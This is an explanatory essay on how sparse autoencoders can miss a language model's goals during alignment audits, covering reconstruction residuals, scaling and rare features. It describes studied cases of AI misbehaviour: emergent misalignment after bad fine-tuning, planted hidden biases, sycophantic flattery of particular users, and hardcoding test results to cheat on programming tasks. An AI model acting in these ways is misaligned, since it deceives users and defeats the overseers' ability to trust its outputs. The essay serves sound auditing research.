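# What sparse dictionaries miss when used to discover a model's goals

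## From a dictionary of features to hypotheses about goals

Alignment auditing means examining an AI system for behaviour or aims that its developers did not intend. With a language model, much of this work consists of sending prompts and looking for patterns in the answers. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can also examine what the model computes as it produces an answer. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents the model's internal state using a few features from a long learned list. People can name many of these features, such as neuroscience, sadness or the Golden Gate Bridge. The auditor looks at which features are active and considers what the model might be pursuing.

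Saying that a model has goals need not imply that it has a mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) allows that even a thermostat, which acts to bring a room to a set temperature, has goals in a thin sense. Knowing a model's goals helps auditors predict what it will do in untested situations. If the list of features leaves a goal out, the auditor may never think to test for it.

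### Why auditors work from the features up

A model's behaviour alone is compatible with too many possible goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons. A model that keeps failing to reach an outcome may have that goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and a model with an unwanted goal may behave well whenever doing so serves that goal. They also had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way across a grid of squares to a marked destination. In one version, they left a key on the grid but removed the door it opened. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. These moves could reflect either a leftover preference for keys or poor planning near a distracting object.

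*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes between behavioural objectives and mesa-objectives. A system's *behavioural objective* is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. Arguably everything has one, including bricks and bottle caps. A *mesa-objective* is the goal that a trained system uses when it searches for the best action. Two models with different mesa-objectives could behave alike on every prompt in a test and behave differently only on other inputs.

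The auditor could instead list worrying goals and check the activations for each, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one named property. Arghal and colleagues also used probes, and recovered a coarse map of the grid showing the goal's approximate location. They knew what to probe for because they had put the goal there themselves. A list drawn up in advance includes only the goals someone thought of. Chalmers makes much the same criticism of probes, and considers it a major strength of SAEs that they don't need such a list. SAEs learn their entries from unlabelled activations and can find a property nobody was looking for. It is harder to say whether they can also find goals that nobody had conceived of.

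### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model handles text in tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, worked with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where that vector has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. A single entry is often hard to interpret, because it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually assume that the meaningful units are directions. Each feature, meaning a property of the input or of the model's own state, has a direction $w_j$, and the activation is roughly a weighted sum:

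$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on the current token, and for most features at any one moment it is zero.

A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly uses far more features than that. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a minimal case. Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, represents both. A positive $h$ means that $f_1$ is present, and a negative $h$ means that $f_2$ is. This encoding fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$, or for one token in ten thousand at $p = 0.01$.

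The scheme depends on treating positive and negative values separately. A linear readout accounts for at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with directions 120 degrees apart. If all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish this state from one where all three are absent. Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time.

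An SAE is an attempt to undo it. The network has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat h$, a reconstruction of the activation. These directions together make up the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, averaged over activations:

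$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The other term is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by $\lambda$. Each active latent adds to the loss, so training favours reconstructions that use few of them. Without this penalty or a similar constraint, a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions could reconstruct the activation in infinitely many ways, and there would be no reason to expect its entries to mean anything. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

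A few measures come up whenever people discuss these dictionaries. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The residual is $h - \hat h$, the part of the activation that the dictionary did not rebuild. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the size of the residual relative to how much activations vary in the first place:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

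where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the average every time. Many papers quote explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU. In practice residuals are often large.

Nothing in the loss refers to the model's features, so careful writers call a dictionary entry a "latent" and keep "feature" for what the model represents. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the two can differ. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, all equally common and about 20 present at a time, then trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and target L0. Three of the four designs reached an explained variance of roughly 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true directions, and in one of them only 3 of the 3,200 had a close match in the dictionary. The fourth, TopK, recovered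 99.9%. So the failure isn't inevitable, but an auditor can't tell from a respectable reconstruction score whether the latents match anything in the model.

### One inspection, step by step

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspection at OpenAI step by step. The researchers were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model turns broadly malicious after fine-tuning (further training) on narrowly bad examples. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, it answered a request for ways to make money quickly with a list that began with robbing a bank.

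The team had trained an SAE on the middle layer of the base model, with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on any token. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, averaged each latent's value over the tokens, and selected the 1,000 latents whose averages had increased the most. They then steered the model with each of these latents by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote, and a grader scored how malicious the answers became. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.

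They started reading examples only at this point. For each of the ten latents, they collected the passages of web text and chat on which it fires most strongly and wrote a label, partly by hand and partly with another model's help. The latent at rank 10 fired on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreaks, so they called it "toxic persona". Several others had to do with sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

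From these labels, the team hypothesized that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice had strengthened the ones who would give it. Steering supported this. Pushing the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction made it malicious, and pushing the fine-tuned models the other way suppressed the malice. The dictionary's label, "toxic persona", names only a kind of character. A person has to infer a candidate goal from it, such as "the model is playing someone who means harm", and then test that inference.

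Wang and colleagues say this was a relatively easy audit. They already knew the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and had a copy of the model from just before it went wrong. When they repeated the ranking without the prompts, comparing latents on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But an auditor who doesn't know the misbehaviour wouldn't know what to score during steering, and would have to read down the list.

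*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instead compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject matter. In each field, it takes the 200 latents with the largest increase as candidates, and a person chooses among them based on their labels.

Often there is no earlier model to compare with. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent look for them with various tools. Their SAE tool ran 50 generic prompts through the model, took the 50 most active latents at each token of one layer, and used a language model to discard tokens whose latents shared no theme. For a model with a planted scepticism about AI regulation, the tool's list included latents for AI governance and for criticism of governmental systems. The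 agent followed this hint by questioning the model about AI policy until the bias showed, so it tested with prompts where OpenAI had used steering.

Wu and Che treat automatically generated labels for latents as hypotheses, because a label can be too broad or rest on a superficial cue. To check the labels, they use text that wasn't used to write them, alter prompts to isolate the labeled property, and intervene on the latents.

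### What has to hold for a goal to turn up

For an inspection of this kind to bring up a particular goal, five things have to be true:

1. The model represents the goal in its activations at the inspected layer.
2. A latent matches that representation.
3. The latent fires on the prompts the auditor examines.
4. The latent ranks high enough for someone to read it.
5. The reader recognises a goal in it.

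The first condition concerns the model, the next two concern the dictionary, and the last two concern how people use it. The detection rate for goals of that kind is the chance that all five hold, which can be low even when each condition seems likely to hold. As an illustration, if each condition held 80% of the time given that the earlier ones did, the goal would be found about a third of the time. This calculation assumes that only one latent could reveal the goal. A goal that leaves traces in several latents has several chances of being noticed, as the cluster of sarcasm latents at OpenAI suggests.

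An SAE trained at one layer shows only what the model represents at that layer, and what an auditor finds also depends on which tokens they examine. When Arghal and colleagues probed their grid-walking model before it reasoned about a move, they found broad spatial cues and longer plans. After the reasoning, the activations related more to the next step. An auditor who looked only at the later tokens would have had less information about the goal.

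The choice of prompts matters most for goals that depend on context. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Fifty generic prompts may well not involve any Anthropic researchers, and then even a latent that perfectly represented this favouritism could never activate.

The ten latents that Wang and colleagues kept ranged from rank 10 to rank 573 in their ordering, and six were beyond rank 200. They found those six because they steered with a thousand candidates. Someone who read labels from the top and stopped at 200 would have missed them, but would have seen the toxic persona latent and the main sarcasm latents.

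An auditing agent can have relevant evidence and still not recognize what it means. Another AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE found a closely related latent, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easy and that generating the right one from a large space of possibilities is the hard part.

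Chalmers gives a deeper reason why goals are hard to recognize. A dictionary mostly yields concepts, but a goal involves a whole proposition and an attitude toward it. If latents for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even an auditor who knows the proposition still needs to know the model's attitude to it, because a model that believes a war has broken out and a model that aims to start one could activate many of the same latents. A list of active latents is therefore better treated as a source of hypotheses about the model's goals, which the auditor still has to test.

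### Goals the model represents and tendencies it merely has

All of this assumes there is a representation to find. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which a neural network would hold in its activations, from dispositions, which it would hold in its weights. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. A model could likewise have a dormant goal, and a dictionary would have a chance of showing it once the right prompt made it active.

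Some dispositions are not explicitly represented inside the system that has them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program that an observer describes as thinking it should get its queen out early, although the program contains no such rule. The description is useful to anyone playing against the program, but the early queen moves result from the rest of its workings, and a search through its internal states for the aim itself would find nothing.

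Language models may be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, without representing pleasing users as a goal. Researchers at Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that they labelled as sycophancy. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. Finding this latent doesn't establish whether the model has the explicit goal of flattering the user. Training that rewarded agreeable answers might instead have made agreement more likely in thousands of separate situations. An SAE could then find latents for the user's opinion, a polite register, or the flattering tone of a reply in progress, but none for the aim of pleasing people, because the model would have no direction for it.

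A tendency of that kind fails the first of the five conditions, and no improvement to the dictionary would change that. It can still do as much damage as a goal the model represents. The three cases look the same to an auditor but call for different responses. If a goal is dormant, the auditor needs different prompts. If the model represents a goal but no latent matches it, the auditor needs a better dictionary or a different tool. If there is only a tendency, the auditor has to watch behaviour, but need not worry much about which goal the behaviour "really" expresses, since there may be no such fact to find.

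## What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary may have no latent for a goal even when the model represents that goal at the layer an auditor inspects. The obvious place to look for what the dictionary lacks is the residual, which anyone with the SAE can compute exactly for every token. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers call this remainder "dark matter". It has no labels, and an auditor who reads only the list of active latents will miss it.

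If the residual were just noise, ignoring it would cost an auditor little. But much of it has structure.

### Splitting the residual

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, made the residual itself the object of study. They assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus something denser, and that an SAE learns only some of the features. If $D$ is the set of features it has learned, the residual has three parts:

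$$h - \hat h = \sum_{j \notin D} f_j w_j \;+\; \mathrm{Dense}(h) \;+\; \sum_{j \in D}\left(f_j w_j - \hat f_j \hat w_j\right)$$

The first sum contains the absent features, which have no latent. $\mathrm{Dense}(h)$ covers whatever does not fit into a few directions, such as noise or a nonlinear code. The last sum is what Engels and colleagues call introduced error. It comes from features that the SAE has learned but rebuilds at the wrong strength $\hat f_j$ or along a slightly wrong direction $\hat w_j$.

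A dictionary could miss a goal even when it contains the right direction, because the latent may respond too weakly or not at all. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) that tested dictionaries on 22 features whose directions they had recovered closely. In a well-trained SAE, the latents for 2 of the 22 features never fired when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded SAE.

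Nobody can observe the three parts separately in a real model, so Engels and colleagues approximated the split with a regression. They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the residual from the activation:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert B h - (h - \hat h)\rVert_2^2$$

An absent feature is a linear part of $h$, so a matrix can extract it if its direction is nearly perpendicular to those the SAE has learned. Introduced error depends on which latents the encoder switches on, which is a nonlinear function of $h$, so a matrix should mostly fail to predict it. The linear error is therefore defined as $B^*h$, and the nonlinear error as the rest of the residual.

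They ran this on 329 public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, and fitted the regression on 150,000 of the remaining activations. On the other 97,000, the prediction had an $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. The $R^2$ was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0, which makes sense if the linear part contains many features that a larger dictionary would have learned.

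Short reconstructions alone don't explain why a matrix can predict the residual from $h$. SAE reconstructions do tend to be too short, by about 10% for Gemma, and a matrix could predict this part of the residual by returning a small copy of $h$. But if it did only that, its prediction would have a cosine similarity with $h$ near 1, and the actual figure was about 0.5.

A second regression predicted only the residual's squared length, and did much better, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95. To see why this might happen, suppose the feature directions $w_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors and each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_j$. The squared length of a sum of such features is the sum of $s_j^2$ over the active ones. The dot product of that vector with $a = \sum_j s_j w_j$ gives the same number, so a linear probe can predict the squared length perfectly. Real features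 overlap and vary in strength, but the prediction should still be close for a vector made of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. Engels and colleagues used this to test what each part of the residual is made of. Linear probes predicted the squared length of the linear error fairly well, and that of the nonlinear error notably less well.

They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These modest differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but they don't rule out that it contains some.

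The nonlinear part of the residual affects the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstruction plus one part of the residual, each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. They also kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower search to choose better latents for each token. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a poor choice of latents was not the main problem.

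Engels and colleagues tested this interpretation by adding known amounts of noise to SAE reconstructions, which stood in for real activations. Their estimates of dense and introduced error followed the added noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. In a similar test with sums of random vectors, the method did not work as expected. So the split is reliable if real activations resemble SAE reconstructions, but how closely they do is part of the question.

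Shi and colleagues add some cautions about these numbers. The $R^2$ values, which range from 0.15 to 0.72, are unweighted averages over the entries of the activation vector, whose variances differ. Suppose one entry of the residual has a variance of 100 and an $R^2$ of 0.2, and another has a variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.8. The average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the regression explains only about 21% of the total variance. The paper's summary that "about half" of the error vector is predictable therefore needs care. The predictable part also may not consist of interpretable features, and the nonlinear part is only what one linear map failed to predict, so it may still contain ordinary features. The main comparisons across widths and sparsities come from one layer in each of the two Gemma models.

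A sizeable part of the residual probably consists of features the dictionary could have included, but nobody knows how many of them concern goals.

### What a wider dictionary recovers

If the dictionary lacks features, the natural remedy is more latents. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the curve fitted to the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues studied, where $n$ is the number of latents:

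$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

The second term shrinks by about a fifth with each doubling of the dictionary, and the first never changes. At two widths, 64 times apart, the curve gives:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(16{,}384) \approx 0.186 + 0.125 = 0.311$$

$$\mathrm{FVU}(1{,}048{,}576) \approx 0.186 + 0.033 = 0.219$$

Using 64 times as many latents lowers the unexplained variance from about 31% to about 22%. The curve's constant term makes up 60% of the unexplained variance at the smaller width and 85% at the larger width. Another 64-fold increase, to 67 million latents, would only lower the unexplained variance to about 19.5% if the curve held that far.

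The constant in the fit is the value the curve approaches at widths beyond any that researchers measured. Shi and colleagues stress that it is not a proved limit for all methods. The fit also uses dictionaries with an L0 of about 60, meaning that about 60 latents are active per token. An SAE that can use more latents per token can reconstruct more, so the floor depends on the chosen sparsity as well as on the model.

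Reconstruction error may have a floor because part of the activation has no sparse structure. Gao and colleagues, who had earlier fitted a similar curve with a constant, tested this by training SAEs on pure Gaussian noise. The exponent on width was about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. At these rates, doubling the dictionary removes about 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations. If activations contain a noise-like component, extra latents would hardly reduce the error on it. Superposition alone doesn't establish a floor, because the known lower bounds on interference between overlapping features concern linear readouts, and an SAE's encoder is nonlinear.

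Engels and colleagues found that the size of a small SAE's error on each token predicts the size of a large SAE's error on the same token quite well, so an auditor who rechecks a suspicious passage with a wider dictionary is not getting an independent check. Dictionaries for neighbouring parts of the model also helped little, as their reconstructions predicted at most about 10% of the residual error.

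The extra latents might capture a goal, though which features an SAE learns first depends a good deal on how common they are. The curve can't show whether they capture one, because it only measures variance.

### Small directions with large effects

Variance is a poor measure of how much a feature matters to what a model does. The standard training loss makes this easy to see. Take a feature whose direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything else in the activation, and suppose its strength on some token is $s$. If the dictionary has a latent for exactly this direction, with value $z$, the feature adds

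$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

to the loss. The minimum is at $z = s - \lambda/2$ when $s$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, and at $z = 0$ otherwise. Below that threshold, the best the SAE can do is leave the latent off and put the whole feature into the residual. The feature's effect on the model's next word does not enter the calculation. A strong feature that does nothing gets a latent, while a weak one that decides between two actions may get none.

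*Features that Make a Difference*, by Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, describes how standard SAEs tend to neglect features that have small activation values but strongly influence outputs. The paper proposes an alternative that also uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation.

SAEs can also capture things that matter little to the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs end to end on GPT-2 small. They inserted the reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers, and penalised changes in the predicted next token instead of errors in the activation. For about the same loss of performance, the standard SAE needed 69 active latents per token and the end-to-end one needed 28. Many of the standard SAE's latents were evidently representing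 things that made little difference to the output.

For example, Shi and colleagues describe a direction in their data that had the highest variance of any at that site. The standard dictionary gave it 593 latents, but past the first token of a text, replacing the activation's value along that direction with the value from another text had practically no effect on the model. An end-to-end variant used two latents for it.

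End-to-end SAEs may also miss some goals. Braun and colleagues define a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour *on the training distribution*. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances may hardly change any prediction on ordinary web text, in which case the end-to-end objective rewards representing it no more than squared error does. The reconstruction may also reach the right output through different computations in the later layers. Braun and colleagues saw signs of this and reduced it by also penalising errors in the activations of later layers.

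The most striking evidence that small components can matter comes from a method called the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. For a layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a small change in the activation on the final layer, over many positions and a thousand prompts:

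$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words gives one direction per word in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions with positive weights.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had already computed a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model answered a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, built from 16 word directions, and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

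The researchers then tried to replace the concept the model had chosen with another one by swapping either the J-space parts of the vectors or the remainders, making every change equally large. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space parts, but in only 5% when they swapped the remainders, which had about 93% of the variance. Swapping the word directions themselves worked in 88% of trials.

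The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so they have some built-in advantage when the test is naming a concept. A second experiment is more informative because the model never names the concept in its output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider, and swapping *spider* for *ant* changes its answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, the J-space part contained roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part produced the answer for the new concept in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed, so that later layers couldn't restore the concept there, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

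A dictionary could lose the entire J-space part of a concept vector from the first experiment and still explain 93% of the vector's variance. The Anthropic researchers found that only a small fraction of SAE latents align with the J-space, but many latents that don't align with it individually might together reconstruct an activation's J-space part. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested how much of that part survives in the reconstruction.

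The J-space may well be relevant to goals. The lens showed words such as *reward* and *bias* in a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that graded it, and *secretly* and *trick* in another that tended to write malicious code. But some behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. After the researchers swapped *Spanish* for *French* in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. A goal that works more like the ability to continue the passage might influence behaviour mostly outside the J-space. The lens is also mostly limited to single-token concepts and relies on a linear approximation, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication of it.

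### Unexplained steps in a circuit

Circuit tracing measures how much of the computation behind one answer passes through latents, rather than how much of an activation the dictionary rebuilds. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of part of the model from its input. The result is a graph with the prompt at one end, the answer at the other, and latents in between. Whatever the transcoders get wrong on that prompt goes into *error nodes*, which have no interpretation.

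Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such graphs a replacement score, which is the share of paths from prompt to answer, weighted by strength, that avoid error nodes. For an 18-layer model, Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer and 0.61 with a transcoder whose latents can write to several layers. Even in the better version, 39% of the weighted influence passed through at least one unexplained step.

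The improvement from 0.37 to 0.61 is probably smaller than it looks. The average path also got shorter, from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and a shorter path has fewer chances to include an error node. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that every path has the average length and each step has the same probability of avoiding an error node. That probability is $0.37^{1/3.7} \approx 0.76$ for the separate transcoders and $0.61^{1/2.3} \approx 0.81$ for the newer kind. At 0.76 per step, shortening the paths to 2.3 steps would raise the score to about 0.54, which is most of the gain. A score based on single connections instead of whole paths rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

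On its own prompt, a graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes supply everything the latents missed. An auditor therefore can't take the exact match as evidence that the latents fully explain the answer. In circuits built from SAEs, Marks and colleagues found that deleting the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit model. Anthropic researchers who applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a goal influences an answer through an error node, the graph will show the size of the influence but not its content.

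### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than their size would suggest. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the errors pathological. If this was right, SAEs were systematically leaving out things the model relied on.

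Gurnee's comparison depends heavily on how the random points were chosen. They were isotropic, meaning that every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an isotropic step goes mostly in directions where they hardly vary. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that the model was much less sensitive to isotropic steps than to random steps that matched the mean and covariance of real activations. They also found that activations sit on plateaus, where a small random change has almost no effect on the output. They suggest that the model may correct small errors spread over many features, because superposition makes such errors routine. A comparison with isotropic noise would then make almost any structured error look bad.

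Their own baseline was also flawed. They moved each activation towards another one, which adds the new activation but also subtracts some of the original, and this subtraction has an especially large effect. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by stepping along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its findings about sensitive directions.

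Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result with isotropic noise, but the gap mostly closed with their new baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched steps, though the comparison varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues later summarised this work as showing that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the results.

The replies weaken the claim that SAEs selectively leave out the most important content, but they shouldn't reassure an auditor much. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations mixes perhaps a few hundred of them, so an error that does as much damage as a step in such a direction is about as harmful as disturbing a random assortment of things the model represents. All of these comparisons also average over many tokens, so the results can look ordinary even if the dictionary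 leaves out one feature that matters a great deal in one situation.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that steps along the directions of end-to-end latents did not change GPT-2's output more than steps along those of standard latents, which suggests that end-to-end training does not solve the problem.

### Looking for a goal in the residual

An auditor can learn almost nothing from the size of the residual about whether a particular goal is missing. Suppose a goal feature is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for 5% of the usual variance on those tokens. Leaving it out adds about $0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00005$ to the FVU. A dictionary without the feature might score 0.21900 and one with it 0.21895, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between two training runs. Conversely, a dictionary with an FVU of 0.3 could contain every feature related to goals and be missing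 mostly grammar and formatting.

The residual is more useful once there is a behaviour to explain. The auditor can replace one layer's activations with their reconstructions at every token and check whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the reconstruction contains enough information to produce the behaviour, although that information may be spread over many latents and hard to read. If the behaviour stops, the residual may contain information the behaviour depends on, or the replacement may have made the model worse at everything. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor should compare the result with the effect of an equally large change in another direction. The dispute over Gurnee's finding shows that this direction has to be realistic.

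Without a known behaviour, the auditor has to interpret the residual. Probes require naming a goal in advance, so in audits of planted goals, researchers have instead trained a second dictionary on the residual. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE on each of the residual's two parts. Each SAE left more than half of the variance in its part unexplained, so a second dictionary also leaves a large residual.

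The residual can still be worth checking token by token. If it is unusually large where a model makes a suspicious choice, the active latents account for that token less completely than for others, and the auditor has a reason to try another layer or method there. The missing part may still be something irrelevant, such as information about punctuation.

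## Rare features and the size of the dictionary

A wider dictionary leaves less of the activation unexplained, but as a first approximation, the extra latents go to the most common features that don't have one yet. A goal that affects a model only in unusual situations may therefore not get a latent until the dictionary is very wide, if it gets one at all.

### Why common features get latents first

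Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Real dictionaries break both assumptions, but with them the average loss becomes a simple sum:

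$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of latents it gets, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss it causes when it is active. $N$ is the size of the dictionary.

In the simplest case, every feature is either off or on at strength 1. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss each time it appears. A feature with one latent adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and further latents don't help. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. The factor $1-\lambda$ is the same for every feature, so the best dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features.

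Suppose also that frequencies follow a power law, $p_i = c\, i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank from most to least common. The total frequency of the features left out is then

$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \approx \int_N^\infty c\,x^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dx = \frac{c}{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

So the part of the loss that extra latents can remove shrinks as a power of the dictionary's size, as researchers have observed. The curve for Gemma 2 9B had an exponent of 0.317, which would correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.3 if the theoretical model's assumptions held.

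A rare goal also has a better chance of getting a latent if the model represents it strongly. Under the standard training loss, a latent for a feature whose strength $s$ is above the threshold of $\lambda/2$ lowers the loss by $(s-\lambda/2)^2$ each time the feature appears. If the feature appears with frequency $p$, the average gain is $p\,(s-\lambda/2)^2$, so a feature that is ten times rarer can compete if it exceeds the threshold by about three times as much. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes an "activation lottery" of this kind, in which an SAE that keeps only the largest latents in a batch favors rare but strong features. In its artificial data, a feature active on 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1 contributes $0.02 \times 1^2 = 0.02$ to the average squared activation, while one active on 20% of samples with a strength of 0.2 contributes only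 $0.2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.008$.

### How rare is too rare

To see what the allocation model implies, take a dictionary of 65,536 latents and suppose that the feature at rank $i$ has frequency $0.1 \times i^{-1.5}$. The last feature to earn a latent then has frequency

$$0.1 \times 65{,}536^{-1.5} = \frac{0.1}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 6 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about 6 occurrences per billion tokens. Researchers often train SAEs on 500 million tokens, which would include this feature about three times. The dictionary has room for it, but an SAE can hardly learn a direction from three examples.

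Nobody knows how many examples of a feature an SAE needs to learn it. If the number were 100, a training run of 500 million tokens would contain enough examples of only the 6,300 or so most common features, less than a tenth of what the dictionary could hold. Getting 100 examples of the rarest feature it could hold would take about 17 billion tokens, and each doubling of the dictionary would multiply the data needed by 2.8. An auditor who wants to find rarer features needs both a larger dictionary and more text.

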